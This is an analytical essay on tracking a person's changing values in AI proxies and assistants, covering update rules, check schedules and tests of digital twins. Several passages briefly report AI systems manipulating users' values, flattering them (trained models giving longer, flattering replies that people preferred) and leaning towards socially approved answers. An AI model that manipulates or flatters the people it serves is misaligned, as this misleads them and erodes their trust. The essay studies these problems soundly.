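*Constructive Alignment* assumes that AI systems will inevitably change people, and proposes five constraints on how they do it. A system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and their deeper values. The person should endorse the outcome at the end, and the system's influence should stay within a set limit. The system should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

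The endorsement constraint uses the person's final values, so on its own it would approve of what happened to Bob. The limit on influence therefore has to do much of the work. It compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have had under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor:

sum of the distances from the baseline at every step ≤ budget

The formula counts a lasting change again at every step. With monthly steps and a budget of 0.6, a shift of 0.05 that lasts a year uses the whole budget, and so does a shift of 0.3 that lasts two months. A small, permanent improvement can therefore use as much of the budget as a large, temporary manipulation. A separate cap on the distance at each step might rule out the larger shift. The formula also does not account for whether a change is for the better.

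*Constructive Alignment* concedes that this baseline is unsuitable when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence, and that designers still have to decide which changes count as improvements. It doesn't specify what the budget or the other limits should be, or test them on people. Its constraints are a useful checklist, but they don't determine whose values should count.

### A rule for Ruth's supplier

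When a change has passed the checks for inconsistency, the supplier can work through these steps:

1. If a new fact explains the change, update the fact and leave Ruth's values as they are.
2. Show Ruth her old and new answers. Ask what changed her mind, who or what influenced her, and whether she wants the proxy to follow her new view.
3. If she does, and there is no sign of deception, pressure or influence from the proxy itself, adopt the change for future votes. She doesn't need to give a good argument for it.
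4. If there is such a sign, stop the proxy from voting on that subject, under either her old or her new values. Correct any false information, tell her what may have influenced her, and have someone independent ask her again once the pressure has eased.
5. If she is still learning to value something, record the direction in which she wants to change and refer the relevant choices to her.
6. If she once made sacrifices for the old value, or asked others to hold her to it, remind her and let her decide how much that should count.

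The rule favours the Ruth of 2026, who can explain herself and will live with the results. Someone who sides with the Russian's wife could reject that starting point, especially if Ruth had asked others to hold her to her old values. The supplier must also judge how much pressure is too much, since no theory gives a threshold.

The hardest case is when Ruth learns that somebody manipulated her and approves of her new values anyway. Adopting them would reward the manipulator, while rejecting them would mean acting on values she no longer holds. Philosophers haven't settled which is worse, so the proxy should leave those votes to her. This requires that she be able to vote, which is one reason disputes over people with dementia are so much harder.

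## Choosing how fast and how often to update

Anyone who keeps a value model up to date has to choose how much weight to give each new answer and how often to ask for one. The best weight depends on how much the person changes between answers relative to how noisy those answers are. The best interval depends on how much of a burden it is to ask and how quickly mistakes become serious. Simple formulas exist for both choices, but nobody can measure their inputs precisely for one person. Researchers have tested most of the newer methods only on simulated preference changes.

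### The moving average

Suppose Ruth's supplier stores a score between 0 and 1 for how far she puts access ahead of cost. The simplest way to update it is to move it part of the way towards each new answer:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

M(t) is the stored score, V(t) is the score from Ruth's latest answers, and the learning rate λ is the weight given to V(t). With λ at 0.1, a stored score of 0.40 and a new score of 0.70 produce an updated score of 0.43.

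This rule trails behind anyone who keeps moving in one direction. Say Ruth's true score rises by v between updates. Each update closes a fraction λ of the gap between Ruth and the model, and then she moves v further away. The gap stops growing when the two amounts are equal:

λ × gap = v, so gap = v/λ

If v is 0.02 and λ is 0.1, the gap settles at 0.2. With monthly updates, the model would keep describing Ruth as she was ten months earlier, no matter how many answers she gave.

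A larger λ reduces the lag but lets more noise into the stored score. If Ruth's answers vary randomly around her true score with variance σ², that noise adds a variance of σ²λ/(2 − λ) to the stored score. The table below keeps the drift at 0.02 per update and assumes σ = 0.3.

| Learning rate λ | Lag | Noise in the stored score | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
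| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

A moving average adapts poorly to sudden changes. If Ruth reverses her view overnight, a moving average with a learning rate of 0.1 takes seven updates to get halfway to her new score. When she has confirmed a change, the supplier should replace the old score instead of averaging it with the new one.

### The best weight when values wander

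People seldom drift at a constant speed in one direction. A more realistic assumption is a random walk, in which Ruth's true score moves up or down between answers by a random amount with variance q. Each answer is her true score plus noise with variance σ². The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from imperfect measurements, gives the best weight for this case.

Let P be the model's uncertainty just after an update, measured as the variance of its error. By the time Ruth answers again, she may have moved, so the uncertainty has grown to P + q. The best weight on her new answer, K, is the model's share of the total uncertainty:

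K = (P + q) / (P + q + σ²)

The less the supplier trusts the old score, the more it should rely on the new answer. The update reduces the uncertainty to (1 − K)(P + q), which works out to Kσ². After enough updates, the uncertainty returns to the same level each time, so P = Kσ². Putting that into the first equation gives:

K²/(1 − K) = q/σ²

K is about 0.10 when the variance of true change is 1% of the variance of the noise, and about 0.62 when the two variances are equal.

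Kiley and Vaisey tested two accounts, settled dispositions and active updating, which are the extreme cases. With a settled disposition, q is 0 and the best estimate is the plain average of all the person's answers. With active updating, the answers have no separate noise, so K is 1 and the supplier should trust only the latest answer.

Real people seem to fall in between, but survey evidence doesn't establish exactly where. If surveys are two years apart, the Dutch panel's slower estimate of change implies a weight of about 0.26 for each survey, while the retest studies' faster estimate implies about 0.7. The lower weight suits a settled adult like Ruth better, for the same reasons that made the Dutch estimate more credible.

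The right weight also depends on how often the supplier asks. With the Dutch figures, it falls from 0.26 for a survey every two years to about 0.06 for a monthly one, because Ruth has less time to change between answers. A supplier that switched to monthly surveys but kept the two-year weight would mostly be tracking the inconsistency in her answers.

A constant weight on new answers is wrong when the model is new and after a major life event. When the model rests on a single interview, a second interview should get about half the weight, since it is about as reliable as the first. The weight should then fall as answers accumulate. If the supplier thinks that becoming a carer could have moved Ruth's values by 0.7 standard deviations in two years, rather than the normal 0.27, the weight on her next answers should rise from 0.26 to about 0.46.

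### Time-weighted training

Direct preference optimisation is a common way to train a language model on pairs of responses in which somebody preferred one to the other. In its standard form, a preference from years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, were early to change this. They multiplied each pair's influence on training by:

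weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

T is the present, t is when the person expressed the preference, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that corresponds to 1 − λ. With γ at 0.95, a preference loses about half its influence in 14 steps.

Tests of time weighting on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, used artificial histories in which typical American opinions gradually turned into German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Time weighting predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. Simply adding the date to each prompt made little difference. Time weighting's advantage reached 20 percentage points when preferences switched suddenly and recently, and the two methods did equally well when nothing changed.

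The paper's mathematical analysis splits the model's error into a learning part and a tracking part, much like the noise and lag described above. Its formula for γ requires a known upper limit on how much preferences have drifted, which nobody has for a real person. The experiments simulated drift by replacing one population's opinions with another's, so they provide little evidence about how one individual changes.

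Another drawback of weighting by age alone is that it discounts values someone like Ruth still holds as quickly as values she has abandoned. *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) instead discounts old statements faster when a new one closely resembles them, because a direct contradiction ("I love X", then "I don't love X") uses nearly the same words. In long conversations, an AI judge preferred the resulting model's replies to the original model's 59.0% of the time, compared with 44.6% for standard training.

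Similar wording is a crude sign of conflict, though. Liao acknowledges that people also use similar wording when they repeat a view or add detail to it, so the method may discount statements that are still true. Two of its features would suit a personal proxy. The system's standing instructions never fade, and Ruth might want the same protection for a rule such as never voting to evict anyone. Liao also recommends telling users whenever a new statement overrides an old one.

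Adjusting how much weight newer preferences get cannot settle whether they should override older ones. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual training methods, makes the related point that developers usually treat a model's old knowledge as factual memory, whereas an old preference may be a commitment.

### Learning from ratings

Some systems update after every interaction instead of retraining on a dated archive. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, built one that summarises product reviews. It keeps a set of weights for what a shopper cares about, picks review sentences to match, and asks the shopper to rate the summary. Each weight then changes as follows:

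new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × (rating − usual rating) × the topic's share of the summary)

The system rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose durability and price each have a weight of 0.5, and the shopper rates a summary that is 80% about durability 0.3 above their usual rating. If the learning rate η is 1, the weight on durability rises to about 0.54 and the weight on price falls to about 0.46.

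Roy and colleagues set η in proportion to one over the square root of the number of ratings, so it shrinks as ratings accumulate. This works well for a shopper with steady tastes but makes the system slow to follow a shopper whose tastes change late. Their upper bound on the system's cumulative error grows with the total amount of drift. In a simulation where a shopper's interest moved from one topic to another, the estimates visibly lagged behind the change. A version that chose sentences partly at random recovered better than one that always chose the highest-scored sentences, since showing people only what they are predicted to like yields little evidence about anything else.

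When the ratings didn't come from the system's own way of representing tastes, the gains over never updating were small, about 0.002 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate study, 61 people preferred summaries written for a given scenario about 70% of the time, but the study didn't test whether the system could track changes in their tastes.

### What should prompt a check

The supplier can ask Ruth at fixed intervals, wait for something to suggest that she has changed, or do both.

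| Schedule | What it catches best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Slow drift that Ruth hasn't noticed | Can miss a sudden change for months |
| After a life event | Changes with a clear starting date | Misses gradual drift and events the supplier never hears about |
| After prediction errors | Changes that affect actual decisions | Someone has to notice the errors, and slips can set it off |
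| Continuous | Small changes in everyday preferences | Most of the evidence is ambiguous |
| Expiry date | Long silences | Detects nothing before the date |

Prediction errors show where the model is failing. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses them to decide which estimates to make less certain. Its system picks one of several language models' responses for a user and receives the user's rating. It keeps a running average of its errors for each user. When a new error exceeds that average, the system lowers its confidence about the features involved in that choice and leaves its other estimates unchanged. If Ruth started to prefer long answers to short ones, the system wouldn't have to relearn that she values accuracy.

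A system with selective forgetting was tested on ratings from 1,500 people, with all of some users' ratings reversed to simulate a change. With half the users' ratings reversed, the system earned an average rating of 0.641 out of 1, compared with 0.616 without selective forgetting and 0.560 for a method that simply discarded old data. A model that never updated did no better than choosing at random. With three-quarters of users' ratings reversed, that model did worse than random, at 0.480 against 0.537. When nobody changed, the full system did about as well as one that always chose its best guess.

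The experiment flipped all of each affected user's ratings together, so it doesn't directly test the case that motivates the method, in which one preference changes and the rest stay the same. The trigger is also too sensitive for a system that has to interrupt someone. It responds after a single surprising rating and fired in about 40% of interactions. Firing that often is harmless when the system only adjusts its own confidence, but Ruth wouldn't tolerate a questionnaire after 40% of her votes.

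Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also prove that no fixed rate of experimentation suits both steady and changing users. Trying alternatives more often speeds recovery when a person has changed but wastes effort when they haven't. This is also a reason to ask Ruth more often when the proxy has been getting her wrong.

### Mistakes the model is sure about

Asking Ruth only when the model is uncertain fails if her values have changed, because an outdated model can still be confident. If it has 20 old answers in which she put cost first, it will confidently predict that she still does, and she won't be asked.

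In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) study an agent that asks questions before acting only when a task seems ambiguous. They prove that if no task seems ambiguous and the user's preferences switch without warning, such an agent can keep making mistakes in proportion to the number of tasks unless it learns from corrections. An agent that corrects itself after the first mistake makes at most about one mistake per switch. Asking beforehand still helps when the agent knows what it is unsure about. If each question has four equally likely answers, two questions can cut the chance of error to a sixteenth.

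The proof assumes that the user sees each mistake and supplies the right answer. Ruth found out about the vote on the lift only by reading the minutes, so her supplier would have to report every vote to her. Even then, she might not bother to object to small mistakes. Routine checks that don't depend on the model's confidence would catch some of those, though the proof doesn't cover them.

An assistant that listens all the time might notice a change without first making a mistake or asking a question, but people often don't announce changes. *STALE* (2026), a paper on assistants' memories, treats this as the central difficulty, because the assistant must infer from indirect evidence that something it stored is no longer true. If Ruth mentions ordering a walking frame for her mother, the assistant should trust her old answers about the lift less. It should ask her about access rather than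 use the remark to change the score.

### How long to wait between routine checks

For fixed intervals, we can work out a reasonable length by balancing the cost of asking against the cost of waiting. Let c be the cost of one check, including Ruth's time and annoyance. Suppose that just after a check the model causes no avoidable loss, and that the expected loss per month then grows steadily, reaching a × t after t months. Over an interval of T months the losses add up to aT²/2, so the average monthly cost is:

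c/T + aT/2

The first part falls as the interval gets longer and the second part rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

T = √(2c/a)

With illustrative values of c = 1 and a = 0.02 per month squared, T is √100, or 10 months. If the stakes are four times as high, a is 0.08 and T falls to 5 months. Because of the square root, the interval changes proportionally less than the stakes do.

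The interval between checks doesn't need to be exact. In the first example, the average loss is 0.20 a month when checking every 10 months, and 0.25 when checking every 5 or every 20 months. Being wrong by a factor of two therefore adds only 25% to the loss, which helps because a supplier can estimate *a* only roughly. One way to estimate it is to measure how fast a model's errors grow as its data get older, as Keswani and colleagues did over several sessions, but for Ruth this would take years.

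The loss grows steadily if Ruth's values follow a random walk and the harm from an error is proportional to its square. If her values drift in one direction, the loss grows slowly at first and then faster, and the best interval depends on a cube root instead of a square root. Quadrupling the stakes would then shorten the interval by about 37%, not by half.

An expiry date covers the case where a check falls due and Ruth doesn't reply. After that date, the proxy must ask her before it acts. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of assistants, uses a similar timer. The program that writes its test conversations records when each preference last came up, and after 30 days by default, the preference can come up again. The 30 days is an adjustable setting for producing test material, not evidence that preferences last a month.

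### When people want to be asked

In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied when people want an assistant to check a preference with them. They sorted preferences into three states. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing has contradicted it, uncertain if the evidence for it is ambiguous or incomplete, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. For each of 500 conversations in five languages, three annotators chose the reply they preferred.

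| What the reply does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the stored preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Changes course | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

The annotators favoured a reply that asked or checked in fewer than one choice in twenty when a preference was established, but in more than half when it was uncertain. Even after a revision, they were almost as likely to want a check as an immediate change of course.

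Language models don't follow this pattern by default. In a test of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the models picked a suitable reply from several options more than 80% of the time in every state. When they wrote their own replies, they used a suitable approach 83% of the time for established preferences but only 37% for uncertain ones and 48% for revised ones, mostly because they kept acting on the old preference. Instructions and examples in the prompt tended to make them more cautious about everything, including settled preferences. Training that rewarded models for internally choosing the same approach as the annotators worked better, raising suitable replies from 55.5% to 65.5% in four open models.

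The annotators judged single replies in invented conversations, so their choices don't show how someone would feel after a year of monthly questions. Repeated questions probably become more annoying, and an irritated person may also answer carelessly, which makes each answer less informative.

Frequent questions might also influence the answers, as they may have done in the kidney experiments. Ruth might remember what she said last month and repeat it to seem consistent, or come to think the lift matters more because the supplier keeps bringing it up. The supplier can reduce these risks by rotating its questions, varying their wording while keeping it neutral, and showing Ruth her old answer only after she has given the new one.

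### What to keep

If the supplier stores only the latest score, it loses the evidence it needs to check its updating rule. If it later decides that its learning rate was too high, or that a neighbour had pressured Ruth, it needs the original answers to rebuild the model. It should store each answer with the date and the exact wording of the question.

A change in preference needs its own record. *TransMem* (2026) describes a memory system that stores the old preference, the new one, the kind of change, the reason for it and the date from which the new preference applies. For example, someone who used to like short solo workouts may prefer longer outdoor activities with other people after joining a hiking group. If the two preferences aren't linked, an assistant may retrieve both and have to guess which is current. The system collects several possible changes before it looks for a real one,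 so that it doesn't record a change because of one odd remark.

On a test of long conversations, the system answered 64.7% of questions correctly with the larger of two language models, compared with 61.6% for the best alternative memory system. It did not score highest in every category. Waiting for several signals could also delay an update when Ruth mentions a change only once, even if she states it clearly.

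More searching doesn't make up for poor records. Jiang and colleagues tested agents that could search a user's history, using GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents still used expired short-term preferences 37% to 40% of the time. The researchers recommend that memory records include how recent a preference is, any evidence against it, and the conditions that should end it. For Ruth, such a condition might be "until the lift is paid for".

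### A schedule for Ruth

Ruth's supplier can combine the schedules so that each makes up for another's weakness. The intervals below come from the formula, with c = 1 and a = 0.08, 0.02 and 0.005 for the three groups of subjects. They are examples, and Ruth should be able to change them.

| When | What the supplier does |
|---|---|
| After every vote | Tells Ruth how the proxy voted and why, with an easy way to object |
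| Before a close vote, or one on a subject where her view is uncertain | Asks her how to vote |
| After two objections in four votes on one subject | Asks again about that subject and her reasons |
| After a major life event | Asks about the affected subjects, treats the answers as provisional and asks again after the waiting period |
| Every 5 months | Checks her views on rents, levies and access |
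| Every 10 months | Checks her views on repairs and new members |
| Every 20 months | Checks her views on noise and shared spaces |
| Two months after an unanswered check | Stops the proxy from voting on that subject until she replies |

If Ruth objected by mistake to 5% of votes, she would make two or more mistaken objections in four votes only about 1.4% of the time. Two objections in four votes are therefore reason enough to ask her again.

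Varying the interval by subject reduces the number of questions she has to answer. If 16 of her 60 questions fall in the first group, 30 in the second and 14 in the third, she answers about 83 routine questions a year. Repeating all 60 every five months would mean answering 144.

Because Ruth has only recently become her mother's carer, votes on care, money and access still go to her. The five-month checks on those subjects should start once she has confirmed her views after at least nine months. At each routine check, the supplier can average small changes in her scores, giving the second set of answers about half the weight and later sets less. When she confirms a change of mind and the change is legitimate, the supplier should replace the old score, keep a dated copy of it and record her reason.

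The supplier should also adjust the intervals as it learns how fast a person changes. If Ruth changes half as fast as the supplier assumed, the 10-month interval should grow to about 14 months, and if she changes twice as fast, it should shrink to about 7.

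## Testing whether the model still matches the person

The most direct test of a value model is to freeze it, wait, and see how well it predicts what the person says later. The score means little by itself, because a model can do well by giving the answers most people would give or by repeating what the person said last time. None of the studies below ran the full test on real people, but they suggest that language models capture only a little of what is particular to one person, and that predicting whether someone will change their mind is harder than describing what they think now.

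### Setting a cut-off date

In a temporal holdout test, the supplier builds the model only from answers Ruth gave before a cut-off date, then has it predict her later answers. The supplier can compare the model's accuracy with how consistently Ruth answers when asked the same questions again, which shows roughly how predictable she is. It can also compare the model with simply repeating Ruth's last answer, which shows what a supplier could achieve without a model.

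Suppose the supplier freezes Ruth's model in 2025 and tests it on her 60 answers from 2026. With the reworded questions, she repeats 54 of her answers after a fortnight but only 48 after a year. Here are three ways to predict the 2026 answers:

| Method | Right on the 48 answers she kept | Right on the 12 she changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat her 2025 answers | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Model A | 43 | 2 | 45 |
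| Model B | 45 | 5 | 50 |

Model A is right 75% of the time, which is worse than the 80% we would get by copying her old answers. Model B does better than copying because it correctly predicts five of her 12 changed answers and gets only three of her unchanged answers wrong. Five is a better result than it seems, because about five of the 12 changes are probably noise, which no model can predict.

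Copying works only for questions Ruth has answered before, but her proxy mostly votes on new proposals. To test how well the model predicts her answers to new questions, the supplier can leave 20 questions out when it builds the model, then compare its predictions with her answers in both years. If it matched 15 answers in 2025 and 12 in 2026, it made five errors at the start, and the three additional errors are an estimate of staleness.

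Three answers out of 20 could easily be chance, though. Even with 60 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 75% could score from about 64% to 86%. Pooling 200 clients with 20 hidden questions each would reduce the margin of error to between one and two points, or somewhat more if each client's errors cluster. The supplier would know how fast its models go out of date on average, but not whether Ruth's model is out of date.

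The supplier also has to use the same underlying language model throughout the test. If it switches to a newer one, the predictions may change even though Ruth's data haven't, and the newer model's training data may include events after the cut-off.

### Normalised accuracy

Park and colleagues used the first yardstick in a 2024 study that encouraged much of the later work. They interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a language-model agent of each person from the interview. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), the agents recovered roughly 85% of the participants' own two-week consistency. This is a normalised accuracy:

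normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / person's retest accuracy

If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, its normalised accuracy is 85%, even though it gets nearly a third of the answers wrong. The adjustment is reasonable because it doesn't penalise the model for questions that people answer inconsistently. Normalised accuracy was similar, at 87.7%, on Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins of more than 2,000 people.

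A model's accuracy can exceed the person's own consistency. In the first example about Ruth, a model that knew all her underlying views would have a normalised accuracy of 108%. A bigger problem is that the formula gives a model credit for answers it could have guessed without knowing anything about the person. And a retest after two weeks can't show how well the model will do after a year.

### Why a high score can hide a generic model

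*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* supplied the missing comparisons. The researchers invited people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. They scored each prediction by its distance from the person's answer, so a prediction that was one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.833.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
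|---|---|---|
| Nothing; answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question alone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The earlier Twin-2K-500 results imply a retest accuracy of about 0.82. If people were equally consistent on the new questions, the full record would have a normalised accuracy of 91%, but random answers would get 77%. It is more informative to measure how far the personal data moved the model from a generic answer towards the person's own consistency:

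(0.748 − 0.734) / (0.82 − 0.734) = 0.16

By this estimate, more than 500 answers from each person closed about a sixth of the gap.

The correlation measures how well the twins rank people on a given question. At a correlation of 0.20, the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting agreement with statements that nearly everyone agrees with. The correlation across people is more relevant to whether Ruth's proxy represents her or a typical resident.

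Using better base models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.232. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes and were, on average, closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the people they represented.

The twins also leaned towards socially approved answers. For example, they were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. This bias could make an outdated model look current. If Ruth's proxy starts supporting the levy for the lift, it may seem to reflect a change in her views when it has only defaulted to the generous answer. The test should therefore include subjects on which Ruth has become less generous.

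### Tests over months and years

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a proper temporal holdout. It used the LISS panel, a long-running survey of Dutch households. In one of its two tasks, language models used 500 people's answers to one-off questionnaires from before 2023 to predict the same people's answers to the panel's regular questionnaires in 2023.

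Without any personal data, GPT-5.4 gave the exact answer 47.8% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash got the best result with personal data, 53.6%, by using a written profile of each person and looking up their most relevant earlier answers. Most of that improvement didn't require a survey history, since Gemini reached 51.5% from background facts such as age, income and household. The models did best on questions that most people answer alike, and they did better on people with common patterns of answers than on people with rare ones.

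The study can't show how much of the error came from people changing. The regular questionnaires repeat the same questions, so many respondents had probably answered the 2023 questions before, but the study withheld those earlier answers from the models. It therefore has no baseline that predicts each person will repeat their last answer. Even a person whose views had stayed fixed for a decade would have been hard to predict from questionnaires on other subjects.

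Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used a survey that questioned Americans 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021. At each wave, they gave the models some of a person's answers and had them predict others from the same wave. Accuracy at the tenth wave was mostly between 0.75 and 0.80. Because the models always had current answers, this doesn't measure how outdated answers would affect accuracy. They also tested whether the models took account of the date.

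The researchers gave four models the correct date, no date, or a false one, and described either COVID-19 or an invented epidemic. These changes mostly had little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 0.784 and 0.788 for one model and between 0.765 and 0.770 for another, although the models could usually identify the date and events when asked. Only one of the four did noticeably worse with past dates or the invented epidemic. Telling Ruth's proxy that it is now 2026 is therefore unlikely to bring it up to date.

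*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had the longest gap between collecting preferences and using them. In November 2023, participants rated AI responses and described how they wanted AI systems to behave. In September 2025, 530 of them talked to four models without knowing which was which. One of the four had learned from their own 22-month-old ratings.

| Model | Chosen as best first reply |
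|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| Neither trained on the ratings nor personalised | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% |

Adapting the model to each person added little to what it had learned from everyone. After full conversations, people rated the adapted model only about 1.5 points higher out of 100. Their old ratings may have gone out of date, each person may have supplied too few ratings, or the method may have been weak. Training another copy on fresh ratings would have helped tell these explanations apart.

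The participants themselves didn't think they had changed much. When Kirk and colleagues showed them their 2023 statements, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Given the chance to edit them, 46.8% did, though mostly in small ways. These results may overstate stability because people saw the old statement first, and agreeing takes less effort than thinking again. The statements also covered only how an AI system should behave, and people's views on that may change at a different rate from their views on rent or religion.

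The experiment also shows why satisfaction is a poor test of a value model. People tended to prefer longer replies and flattering ones, and the trained models produced more of both. Ruth might like a proxy that agrees with her warmly in conversation but votes against what she wants.

### Predicting whether someone will change

*HugAgent* by Li, Mo and colleagues, the experiment behind 虎嗅网's report, tests describing a person's current beliefs separately from predicting how they would respond to new evidence. Its 54 participants discussed healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning in interviews. They also rated their support for policies and said how that support would change under new conditions, such as a rule that cameras keep footage for only two days. The models had to predict both the ratings and the changes from the interviews.

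| | Current beliefs | Response to new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People retested after 14 days | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |

The retest figures are rough because they come from only 13 people. Even so, the models were clearly further from human consistency on responses to new evidence than on current beliefs. GPT-4o beat the most common answer by nine points on current beliefs and by five on responses to new evidence. The newer models improved on responses to new evidence but hardly at all on current beliefs.

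The scoring was also lenient. On a ten-point scale, a prediction within two points counted as correct, so a model that expected no change would be scored as correct for anyone who moved by two points or less.

Li and colleagues then split the errors into failing to detect that someone's view would change and getting the direction of the change wrong. On healthcare, GPT-4o scored 88.9% for direction but 49.4% for detecting change. An open model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 84.3% for direction and 33.2% for detection. The models tended to predict that people's views would stay the same. (The detection scores can't cover all cases, since GPT-4o gave the right overall answer of "up", "down" or "no change" 77% of the time.)

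The direction of a change is easier to predict than whether it will happen, because direction usually follows from what someone cares about. If a person worries about privacy, a shorter limit on keeping footage will make them more favourable to cameras, if it affects them at all. Whether it does depends on how firmly they hold their view and what else influences it, which people rarely explain in an interview. Using more of the interview improved predictions of current beliefs by about five points but changed predictions of responses to evidence by no more than one.

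Ruth's supplier faces the same difficulty. It can easily predict that she would support the lift if she came to care more about access, but it doesn't know whether she has. *HugAgent* may make the task look easier than it is, because it told its models exactly what new evidence the person was considering. It also measured people's stated reactions to hypothetical conditions rather than changes over time.

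### Planting a change in a simulated user

With a simulated user, researchers know exactly what changed and when. *HorizonBench* has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. She mentions the new job but never says that her preference has changed. The assistant must choose from five replies, one of which suits the old preference.

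The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had removed every question that any of five screening models could answer without the history. When models were wrong, they chose the old preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were evenly spread.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was only 2.7 percentage points. The models were also poor at finding and applying preferences that had stayed the same, so most of their difficulty did not come from change.

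The researchers tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, on 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 scored 63.5%. With only the relevant conversations, which should have made the task easier, they scored 27.0% and 58.0%. GPT-6 Astra chose the old preference on 76 questions, more often than it chose the current one. Gemini 4 chose the old preference on 47.

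The scores rose to 49.0% and 69.0% with one added sentence in which the user stated the change. The models already had the right evidence but often failed to infer the change from it. For Ruth's supplier, a plain statement from her is more useful than a better search of her old conversations.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act for a user, for example by ordering food or booking travel. Between tasks, the researchers added, removed or altered some preferences of the 56 simulated users, and the agent had to infer the changes from conversations and records of purchases and searches. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 (since superseded), completed 50.3% of tasks on average, but only 33.7% of tasks on all four attempts.

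These scores reflect other failures as well as outdated preferences. Even with a correct list of current preferences, the Claude models averaged only 51.2%. The agents did especially badly on tasks where they had to notice that information was missing and ask for it or look it up. The Claude models averaged 27.4% on these tasks, compared with 46.0% on ordinary personalised tasks.

### What simulated users cannot show

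The changes in each *HorizonBench* user's preferences were generated by a language model. In a check of 60 questions, most annotators picked the intended new preference on 87% of them, so the changes were plausible. But they may not match how most people change after an event such as becoming a chief executive.

To make the frequency of change more realistic, the researchers also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Before a planned event, each person rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Of 470 events, 17.5% met that definition. The share would be 46% with a two-point threshold and 7% with a four-point threshold.

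Even the 17.5% probably includes some noise, because the calculation doesn't subtract people's ordinary inconsistency. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, most events didn't produce a large change, whereas 59% of the benchmark's questions concern a preference that has changed. Tuning an assistant to do well on the benchmark could therefore make it too ready to assume that Ruth has changed.

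Simulated people are also poor substitutes for specific real people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants and rank the same four models. Overall, its rankings put the models in nearly the right order. But it picked the individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time when it read their real conversations and 32.3% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

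Simulated users are therefore most useful for finding faults. If an assistant misses a change the user has stated plainly, it will probably miss some of Ruth's too. If it passes, the supplier still doesn't know how it will handle gradual drift, answers that waver, or a change Ruth hasn't noticed herself.

### Signs of a stale model in use

Between formal tests, the supplier can watch for signs that Ruth's model is out of date. Each sign could have other causes, and the studies above didn't test how reliable the signs are.

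| Sign | What else could explain it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's objections concern one subject and all point the same way | The original survey never covered that subject properly | Whether the model predicted her hidden 2025 answers on it |
| The proxy makes more mistakes when it relies on older answers | The older questions were vaguer | Whether rewording them changes her answers |
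| Copying Ruth's latest answers works better than the model | The model was never accurate | How it compared with copying when it was new |
| The proxy's reasons mention an old job, price or neighbour | A fact has changed but her values haven't | Whether correcting the fact changes its vote |
| Ruth says "I used to" or "not any more" | She is joking, or the change is temporary | Her answer to a direct question |
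| The proxy stays confident on a subject where she keeps correcting it | It isn't storing her corrections | Whether the corrections appear in its records |

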